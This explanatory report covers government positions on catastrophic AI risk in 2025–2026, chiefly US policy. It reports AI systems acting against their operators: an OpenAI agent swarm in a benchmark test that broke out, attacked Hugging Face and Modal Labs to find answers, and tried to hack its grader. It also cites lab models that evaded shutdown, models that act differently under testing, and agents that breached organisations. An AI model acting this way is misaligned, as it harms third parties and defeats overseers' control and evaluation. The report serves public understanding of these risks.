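# How governments differ on catastrophic AI risk, and what that does to international agreement

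## What do governments mean by catastrophic AI risk, and what evidence do they have?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or the failure of vital systems, such as power grids, hospitals or payment networks. People might misuse AI, developers might lose control of a system they built, or armed forces might let AI escalate a conflict further than anyone intended. Governments made their first joint written statement on the subject in November 2023, when 28 countries, including China, India and the United States, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The signatories acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Three years later, they disagree about how likely that harm is, how it would happen, and whether outsiders should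 have a say in how a country prevents it.

The systems in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading ones, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, so most other governments have to form a view on a danger that would probably begin abroad.

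Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that could end humanity or permanently remove its control over its own future. An engineered virus that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential. A government can therefore take catastrophic risk seriously while considering extinction far-fetched. Official texts tend to use the broader term. The UN panel warns of "catastrophic outcomes" in its executive summary but does not mention extinction there.

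### Reading a government's stance

A government's stance on catastrophic AI risk has four levels, which are its leader's statements, its official documents, its laws and budgets, and the agreements it signs. Different people work at each level, and their positions often conflict.

In autumn 2026, for example, US President Donald Trump played down the wider worries about AI and warned that strict rules could slow the country's progress, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Legislation had largely stalled, Stanton (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Yet in September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, applauded the move in *We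 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The speeches alone would not have led anyone to expect a hotline, and judging by the hotline alone would exaggerate how much binds American companies at home.

### What scientists told every government in 2026

Two groups of scientists assessed the risk for governments in 2026. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl led more than 100 experts in writing *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), part of a series commissioned by the countries at Bletchley. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, each nominated an adviser, but the writers kept full control of the text. The report came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before that month's AI summit in India (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). It makes no specific policy recommendations (Australia's Department of Industry,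 *International AI safety report 2026*), and the United States declined to endorse it.

The other group is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. Its 40 members include two Americans, two Chinese, a Russian and an Iranian, all serving in a personal capacity. Secretary-General António Guterres introduced their first report on 1 July 2026, at the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The members claim "broad consensus" but say that none of them need endorse every point. Because the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one group and co-chairs the other, their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two separate bodies.

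Both groups had trouble getting evidence. The United Nations panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Bengio and colleagues also found that reliable safety testing before release had become harder, according to highlights reprinted on the blog barnoldlaw (2026). The panel reports that models may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

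### The routes to catastrophe

Governments name five routes. Three of them are forms of misuse, meaning that people use AI to do harm.

Biological and chemical weapons are usually the first example given of catastrophic AI risk. A model that explains laboratory technique well enough might let an untrained person do what used to take an expert. Governments widely accept this risk but have little to measure it by. According to the extract in barnoldlaw, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their testers could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That falls well short of demonstrating that the models provide such help. Bengio and colleagues noted "substantial uncertainty" about the increase in real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making these weapons, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities,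 Risks, and Safeguards*.

Cyberattack is the least disputed route, because people already use AI this way. AI companies' own security analyses describe criminals and state-associated groups using the tools in operations. The United Nations panel adds figures on what frontier models could do by spring 2026:

- One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that specialists regard as among the most secure, through which an attacker could crash a machine remotely.
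- Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser went from a 2025 baseline of 20 to 30 up to 423 in April 2026, after its developers began using advanced models.
- On CyberGym, a test in which an agent must reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

The Firefox figure is a count of repairs. Attackers and defenders use the same ability, and it is unclear which side gains more from it, or how quickly.

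Mass manipulation is harder to classify as a catastrophic risk. The panel cites experiments in which extra training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and in which raters judged between 15% and 40% of the claims from models tuned to persuade to be probable misinformation. False claims were as persuasive as true ones. But the panel describes the damage as a gradual erosion of trust and democratic debate, which is a different kind of harm from mass death. Governments can agree that manipulation is a problem and still disagree about whether it is catastrophic. They also disagree about remedies, because some states see censorship in measures that others call protection against manipulation.

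Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop. It mainly concerns agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools and little supervision. It is the most disputed of the five routes. Britain, whose AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, asked in November 2026 for a global agreement on loss of control, while other governments hardly mention it. In February Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for such scenarios, though they were improving in relevant ones such as working autonomously. The UN panel sounded more worried in July. It wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, that nobody can offer a scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that AI systems in laboratory settings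 had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Its summary gave no probability. Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, reported the finding as saying that nobody can guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm, which goes further than the panel's sentence about instructions.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement, would make this route more dangerous. According to the panel, AI developers reportedly already use AI to generate 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect the resulting feedback loop to speed up progress, which would leave less time to check whether each new system does what its makers intend.

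The last route is AI in military decisions, where a system might misread an attack or leave commanders less time to think. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, so both leading AI powers support the narrowest version of this concern. But governments have no shared scientific assessment of the risk. The February report's three categories of risk do not include military use (IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists them as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks), and the UN panel did not give it a chapter of its own.

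### The incidents of summer 2026

On 16 July 2026, ten days after the UN panel published its laboratory findings, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed a real-world attack on its systems. On 20 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, according to its "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (OpenAI, August 2026).

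OpenAI had been testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of whether AI can exploit real software flaws. It had made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests for the test. According to OpenAI's account in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a piece of network software, gained higher access rights until they reached a machine with an internet connection, and concluded that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions. They also targeted another company, Modal Labs, and the activity lasted four days in all, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*.

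Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the swarm had essentially acted as a "fanatically devoted collective". He said the agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. His description is not neutral, since he runs a competitor of OpenAI and was arguing for a slower pace.

This was a loss of control in the sense that OpenAI's agents acted against its intentions. OpenAI had set them a hacking test but had not told them to attack another company. It could still stop them once it knew. Governments should worry more that OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the likely source until nine days after the attack began. However, the models were running with weakened refusals, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

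There were other such episodes. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent had opened non-public government files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests").

### The companies ask governments to act

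Late that month employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later passed 1,200. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The signatories wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research and that each company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone. Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

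That restraint helped the letter attract signatures. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signatories avoided spelling out the existential threat, so that people could sign without sharing a view of it. Some people signed despite large doubts. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but weak evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

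In his September essay Amodei went further than the letter and called for a slower pace now. He gave two reasons: since roughly the summer AI had been advancing much faster because AI was helping to build it, and the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a more capable swarm might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a worry about a trend, and he offered it as one. His plan has three steps, each with a part for governments:

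1. Companies give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this alone and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with due regard to verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it.

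OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed. Trump refused, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Trump's reply is a version of the race argument, the claim that a country must not slow its AI development because a rival would then take the lead. Amodei accepts much of it, and wants tighter limits on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment so that the American lead leaves room for caution. His critics can fairly point out that these limits would also benefit his company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* noted.

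In the sequel of 30 November, Amodei outlined five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or releasing it. State agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the law would require embedded evaluators. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve later ones, and the government could block training or deployment where capabilities had passed set limits and safeguards had not kept up. Federal rules would be a minimum that individual states could exceed. Anthropic has begun to follow some of this voluntarily, in a weaker form. It plans to try a wait of 14 days, InfoCom reports, and it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

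Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. But Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders want a bill. Some Democrats want much more than Amodei does. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, repeated his call for a ban the same night, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (thezvi) replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this objection seems to assume America would pause without China, and asked Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included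 every relevant party.

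## What do Trump and his officials say about the danger?

Trump rejected new guardrails for AI within two days of Amodei's September essay. He and his officials have made four claims about the danger since taking office in 2025, and they often run them together in a single answer:

- Catastrophe will not happen.
- The risks are manageable.
- China would win if America slowed down.
- International bodies must not govern AI.

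These claims need different evidence. A person could expect AI to kill millions of people and still distrust the United Nations to prevent it. A treaty with China could also appeal to someone who thinks the danger is imaginary but wants better relations. Trump has said in one speech both that catastrophe will not happen and that the risks are manageable. Those two claims are in tension, because a danger that does not exist does not need to be managed.

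### Vance in Paris, February 2025

Vice President JD Vance gave the administration's first full account of its views on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. Adamson and Madhani (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said that power plants and chip factories would win the future, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not.

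He did not deny that AI could be dangerous. Near the end he said that safety concerns would not all "go out the window", but that leaders had to focus on the opportunity. The day before, he had held a sabre that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. It made him think of weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands and serve liberty in the right ones, and he spoke of AI in the same terms.

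The sabre comparison works for misuse, and Vance promised to stop hostile governments from stealing American AI and chip technology. It does not work for loss of control, because a sabre cannot act on its own. Vance did not mention loss of control or extinction in Paris. He was less confident three months later, when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him in a *New York Times* interview whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

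### Trump calls the fear a hoax, September 2026

Trump spoke about the danger much more often once the companies started asking for a slower pace. On 14 September 2026 he played down the need for new guardrails, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026). Axios quoted him as saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (September 2026). He was claiming that the risks are manageable, but that depends on the president learning of a problem in time. OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents as the likely source of the July attack.

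That month Trump also called Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Trump said over the speakerphone that neither the robots nor the AI would be taking over and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express. He added that people who attacked AI were helping those who did not want it to succeed, possibly including China. This was his flattest denial, but he denied only an AI takeover, which is one of several routes to catastrophe. He also suggested a motive for the warnings but gave no evidence against them.

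Trump repeated the charge at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. iDNES.cz's *Trump při projevu v OSN řekl, že po amerických volbách Írán chtít* reports that he called the warnings a hoax, like those about open borders, Russia, Ukraine and global warming. NPR's *Trump lays out his agenda as middle powers call for more cooperation* (Kelemen, 2026) reports the same message. The comparison groups AI risk with the causes of Trump's political opponents, which poorly describes the people who were warning about it. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who all run AI companies, had called for a slower pace that month, and Musk attended a state dinner at Trump's White House shortly afterwards.

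*Trump* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, quotes the AI passage of the speech. Trump said that whoever wins the technology wins, that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", and that he would not stifle something that might be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He also said that "we have to be careful" and that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would rein things in if necessary. A moment later he said the government would encourage the technology, not rein it in.

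In the same speech, Trump announced that US government documents would call AI "super intelligence", or SI (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). He said that "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses human beings, but Trump means AI in general, so his vow not to stifle SI covers everything from chatbots to frontier models. In October he called anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" an enemy, but he said "AI" several times in an interview the next month, according to SMARTmania's *Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc*.

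### "I don't mind guardrails," November 2026

Douthat conducted that interview for CBS's *60 Minutes* at the White House on 6 November, three days after the Republicans lost both houses of Congress. CBS broadcast it on 8 November. Trump seemed "surprisingly reflective" to Douthat, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026).

When Douthat told Trump that heads of AI companies themselves spoke of a 10% chance that the technology would destroy humanity, Trump replied that China would have it anyway, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) quotes him as saying that the risk was "not nearly as real" as people in the industry said and that it "can be managed". Asked about working with Democrats on AI safety, he said "absolutely". He told Douthat that he did not mind guardrails but did not want to put the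 country in "a deep second position" behind China. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* noted that it was unclear how far this openness went.

The best-known line from the interview, that the race with China "makes it worth the risk", is probably Douthat's rather than Trump's. Freedom Bunker attributes it to Trump, but it reads like Douthat summing up Trump's position. Douthat immediately offered an alternative, that Trump did not think the risk was real, and Trump took it up. He was saying that the risk was small, not agreeing to run a serious risk of extinction to beat China.

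On 19 November Trump addressed the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen, China. He said SI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. He also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". Taken literally, that would rule out the guardrails he had accepted on television eleven days earlier. But he was speaking to foreign leaders about international rules, and the two statements are consistent if he meant "control" by outsiders.

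| Claim | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe will not happen | Fear of AI takeover is a "hoax" | The risk is "not nearly as real" as people say, and SI has "some bad elements" |
| The risks are manageable | A strong president and the Justice Department are enough | The Justice Department handles the risk, and guardrails are acceptable if America stays ahead |
| China would win if America slowed | America leads "by a lot" and must keep its lead | China is a year behind, and America must not fall to second |
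| International bodies must not govern AI | America "totally rejects" a globalist scheme of control | America opposes "any form of globalist regulation" |

Trump's estimate of the danger rose from zero to low, and he came to include legislation among the possible ways to manage it. His views on China and on international control did not change. The shift is modest, and he named no particular safeguard that he would sign. It still matters for anyone trying to persuade him, because evidence can change a person's estimate of a risk, but someone who thinks the risk is a hoax will tend to treat new evidence as part of the hoax.

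### The race argument

Trump's views on China carry most of the weight in his case against slowing down. Put as carefully as possible, the race argument has four steps:

1. Somebody will build much more capable AI soon, whatever the United States does. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," Trump told Douthat.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a large economic and military advantage that a rival cannot easily undo.
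3. China's government would use that advantage in worse ways than an American government would. Vance gave the reasons in Paris, where he said that authoritarian states had used AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda.
4. If America slowed down alone, it would hand the advantage to China and make nobody safer, because Chinese developers would carry on.

An example with invented numbers shows why this argument persuades people. Suppose that building very powerful AI at full speed has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, that building it carefully has a 5% chance, and that only the country that gets there first matters. If America slows down and China overtakes it at full speed, the world still faces a 10% chance of catastrophe, and China has the lead. On those assumptions, an American slowdown achieves nothing. But if America is far enough ahead to be careful and still finish first,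 the world faces a 5% chance, and full speed would double the danger for no benefit. So the argument depends on how large America's lead is, whether China would keep going if America slowed down, and whether being first protects anyone from the danger.

Trump has not been very precise about America's lead over China. In September he described it as "a lot", and in November he told Douthat that China was "one year behind us, which is amazing". RedState's writer pointed to the number of data centres, which is 376 in China and between 4,767 and 5,427 in the United States, depending on how one counts. This is a weak measure because a single large data centre can hold more computing power than hundreds of small ones. The United Nations panel's estimates of each country's share of computing power are a better guide to who can train the largest models, but they don't measure the gap in months between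 the best American and Chinese models.

If Trump's figure of a year is about right, it weakens his conclusion, because a short delay would endanger a long lead less than a short one. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would take up between a sixth and a quarter of a one-year lead. Four such waits in a year would add up to between 240 and 360 days, although the companies' other work would continue in the meantime. A one-year lead therefore leaves room for some caution but not for an open-ended halt.

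Trump's statement that China "has no guardrails" is false if taken literally, because the Chinese government has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023. Douthat made a different objection, that a totalitarian state is itself a guardrail. Trump agreed, saying that in China whatever Xi says goes, while his own power was "pretty strong, but it's not quite that strong". This complicates the race argument, because a leader who can order every laboratory in his country to stop is better placed than Trump to deliver his half of a joint slowdown. But Xi may not want one, and Trump described him as "all-in" on the technology.

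Being first offers the least protection against loss of control. Wanting the better weapon makes sense if the worry is that a rival will use AI as a weapon, but if developers cannot control their own systems, the country in front meets that problem first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company, so the American lead did nothing to prevent that incident. An American success also would not remove the danger from a Chinese system built carelessly a year later. A lead can help if the leader gives up part of it to test and contain new models, as Amodei proposes. Trump has so far talked about extending the lead and never about giving up any of it.

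Trump's supporters can reasonably answer that it may be safer for accidents to happen in the United States. OpenAI published a report on its agents' attack, which foreign governments could read, but they might never hear about a similar accident in a Chinese laboratory. This is a reason to prefer an American lead, but not a faster American pace. The race argument also does not address the possibility of both countries slowing down together, which *Pacing the Frontier* asked governments to make possible. To rule out a joint slowdown, the administration must also assume that no agreement with China could work.

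### Who would manage the risk?

When Douthat asked why he was not worried, Trump said that the Justice Department could manage the risk and gave an example. He said officials had telephoned a man reported for "doing something bad with AI" and told him to get ready for jail and kiss his wife goodnight, after which the man "totally" changed everything. Trump agreed that the man led one of the big AI companies but would not name him. SMARTmania noted that nobody has publicly confirmed the story and no legal case has come to light. Trump also said that "very brilliant people" were watching all the companies.

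Even if the story is true, it only shows that the government can frighten an executive after somebody reports him. Prosecutors look for a person who did something wrong. That suits some kinds of misuse, such as a criminal using a model to break into a bank, though prosecutors would usually arrive after the damage. It suits loss of control badly, as when OpenAI's agents attacked another company without anyone telling them to. A prosecutor might still charge a company's managers with recklessness, and fear of that could make them more careful. But they would need to know what counts as reckless, and that would have to be written into a law or a standard.

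The Justice Department also challenges individual states' AI laws in court, under an order Trump signed in December 2025. This led Lautier to remark that the president accepts only guardrails that have not been written yet.

### The case against regulation

Vance argued in Paris that safety rules help the companies already on top. He said the people who ask for regulation most aggressively "very often" have an advantage in the market, so when a "massive incumbent" wants safety rules, politicians should ask whom the rules would benefit. His example was the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. He said small firms have to pay endless legal costs or risk huge fines, and some block European users instead.

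His suspicion looks more plausible since September 2026, when some of the biggest names in the industry asked for limits. That is a reason to read their proposals closely, but not to think that the danger is small. The United Nations panel's scientists, who as a group have no models to sell, also warned of catastrophic outcomes. Whether a rule favours incumbents depends on how legislators write it. A rule that applied only to frontier models would spare the start-ups and graduate students whom Vance wanted to protect. It would still make it harder for a company to break into the top group, because rich companies can more easily afford outside evaluators and long tests. People who oppose rules can also have suspect motives. Huang, who heard Trump call the whole thing a hoax, sells chips and would lose sales in a slowdown.

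Vance's other main argument was that overregulation would deter innovators from taking risks, and that a new industrial revolution, which he compared to the one brought by the steam engine, would then never happen. Delaying a useful medicine or a cheaper source of energy does harm people. But most of the proposals in 2026 were to delay the most capable models by weeks or months, and a society can make up for a late invention more easily than for a catastrophe. Vance's warning is a stronger argument against permanent bans, such as the one Casar and Sanders want.

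### The case against international control

Only some of the administration's objections to international control of AI are about AI. At the General Assembly, Trump raised the subject alongside his opposition to global taxes and global government, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026). He also called on countries to leave the International Criminal Court. This objection is to international authority in general, so better evidence about AI would probably not change it. At the same gathering, Guterres called for a stronger UN and spoke of "artificial agents going rogue".

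Vance gave more specific reasons in Paris. He feared that rules for AI would become rules for speech, and he pointed to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to police some content. He said that America "cannot and will not" accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also warned other countries that partnering with authoritarian regimes is never worth it in the long term. His complaint on behalf of American companies has a solid basis. They build many of the leading frontier models, so they would bear much of the burden of any global rule, while most of the governments voting for it would bear none.

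Those other governments can reply that they carry some of the risk. In June, an American company's mistake affected Australia when an OpenAI agent opened files on the country's Medicare portal. No Australian law could have set safety standards inside OpenAI's laboratory. An international body is one way to give the people at risk a say. A government could also bargain directly with Washington or refuse to let unsafe models operate in its market, though Vance told Europeans not to do roughly the second.

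The president and his officials differ in tone more than in policy. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies, and he listed a fixation on "so-called existential risk" among the dangers to progress. Trump said something similar a year later, but used the word "hoax". Vance was more open to international regulation. In Paris he said that America did not want to go it alone and that trust required "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it. Trump made no such exception in Shenzhen, where he rejected "any form" of globalist regulation.

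In practice Trump makes exceptions. His White House arranged the hotline with China, and on 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen speech, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, Asianet Newsable reported. Neither the hotline nor the declaration lets an outside body decide what an American company may build.

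## What has the US government done about the risk?

Trump's government has done more about catastrophic AI risk than his speeches suggest, but nearly everything it asks of companies is voluntary. This is partly because a president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies, but can force a private company to act only where Congress has given him that power. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, so the federal measures since January 2025 are mostly instructions to agencies and invitations to companies.

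| Measure | Date | Whom it binds | What a company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Biden's Executive Order 14110 | January 2025 | Federal agencies | Nothing, and a duty to share safety test results ended |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Nobody directly | Nothing |
| Order against state AI laws | December 2025 | Federal agencies | Nothing |
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies | Nothing, but it may offer early access to its models |
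| Memorandum NSPM-11 | 5 June 2026 | Military and intelligence agencies | Accept the contract terms if it sells to them |
| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | Six companies, "morally" | Set up controls, an audit and a board committee |

### Undoing Biden's order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president demand information from industry. Most of the order was milder, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes it as applying mainly to the government. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) called it a light-touch approach.

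Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which required agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan for American dominance in AI. The new order did not replace the requirement to share test results.

Biden's administration had also created a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He kept its testing role, telling the centre to sign voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of what models could contribute to cyberattacks and to biological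 and chemical weapons. CAISI concentrates on national security risks, whereas the old institute took a broader view of safety. Neither body could require a company to hand over a model.

### The AI Action Plan, July 2025

The plan, *Winning the Race*, is mainly about growth. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* lists the plan's three jobs for government as accelerating innovation, building infrastructure and making American technology the foundation of AI deployment around the world. But a few passages deal with catastrophic risk, and they are more serious than anything Trump or Vance had said in public.

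The plan's most practical measure concerns biology. Someone who wants to build a virus from scratch usually has to order pieces of synthetic DNA from a commercial supplier. The plan would require every institution that receives federal research money to buy only from suppliers that compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The government would enforce this instead of accepting a signed promise. Screening DNA orders would work even if nobody can measure how much a chatbot helps a novice, because the novice would still need to obtain the physical DNA. But the rule would cover only institutions with federal funding, so a private or foreign buyer could use a supplier that doesn't screen.

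America's AI Action Plan acknowledges that the most powerful AI systems might soon create new national security risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate frontier models in partnership with the companies that make them.

The plan comes closest to addressing loss of control where it recommends research, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, into how models work inside and how people can control them. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. However, the main problem it identifies is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, where lives depend on them. That is a real reason to study control, but it is narrower than the fear that a system might act against everyone.

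None of this binds companies. The plan is a list of recommendations, and when a House subcommittee examined it in January 2026, the subcommittee's purpose was still to inform future legislation, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

### Washington against the states

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. The order repealed no state laws, because only Congress or a court can override them. The White House has since asked Congress to adopt a national framework that would pre-empt state laws and create no new regulators, according to a machine-made summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy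 Framework for AI 2026* (2026), which the database's editors had not yet checked.

This dispute bears directly on catastrophic risk, because states have written the binding rules that Congress has not. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come by one of several routes:

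- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A California law explicitly covers loss of control of AI. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

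The law has two large gaps. First, companies write their own frameworks, and the state can punish them for breaking a framework but not for writing a weak one. Second, loss of control counts as a reportable incident in its own right only if somebody dies or is injured. The July attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so on a literal reading it would probably not have qualified as a loss-of-control incident.

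Plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face attack accuse OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud statute, and they rely on SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). If a court agreed, companies would have a financial reason to control their agents even without federal action.

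New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. In both states the deadline runs only from when the company knows about the incident, so neither deadline would have shortened the nine days OpenAI took to identify its own agents.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. The bill would have given the state a say in who inspects AI models, which neither SB 53 nor any federal measure does.

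### The security turn of June 2026

The administration changed direction after Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to a few trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks. Anthropic added another 150 organisations on 2 June, according to Fortune (2026). Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day. Tom's Hardware reported that in May he had declined to sign a draft under which the government would have asked for 90 days of access to new models, and that the final version reduced this to a maximum of 30 days.

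The order is printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its system for frontier models works like this:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, build a classified test of how good models are at cyber operations.
2. They set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models are above it and therefore count as "covered frontier models".
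3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building would qualify.
4. If it would, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that hospitals, banks and other vital services can repair their systems before attackers get similar tools.

A company that ignores all of this faces no penalty. The order also bars officials from treating it as authority for mandatory licensing or permits. It does not name CAISI. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only one of the bodies that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA must consult, so the leading role in testing for cyber risk has moved from a civilian standards agency towards an intelligence agency.

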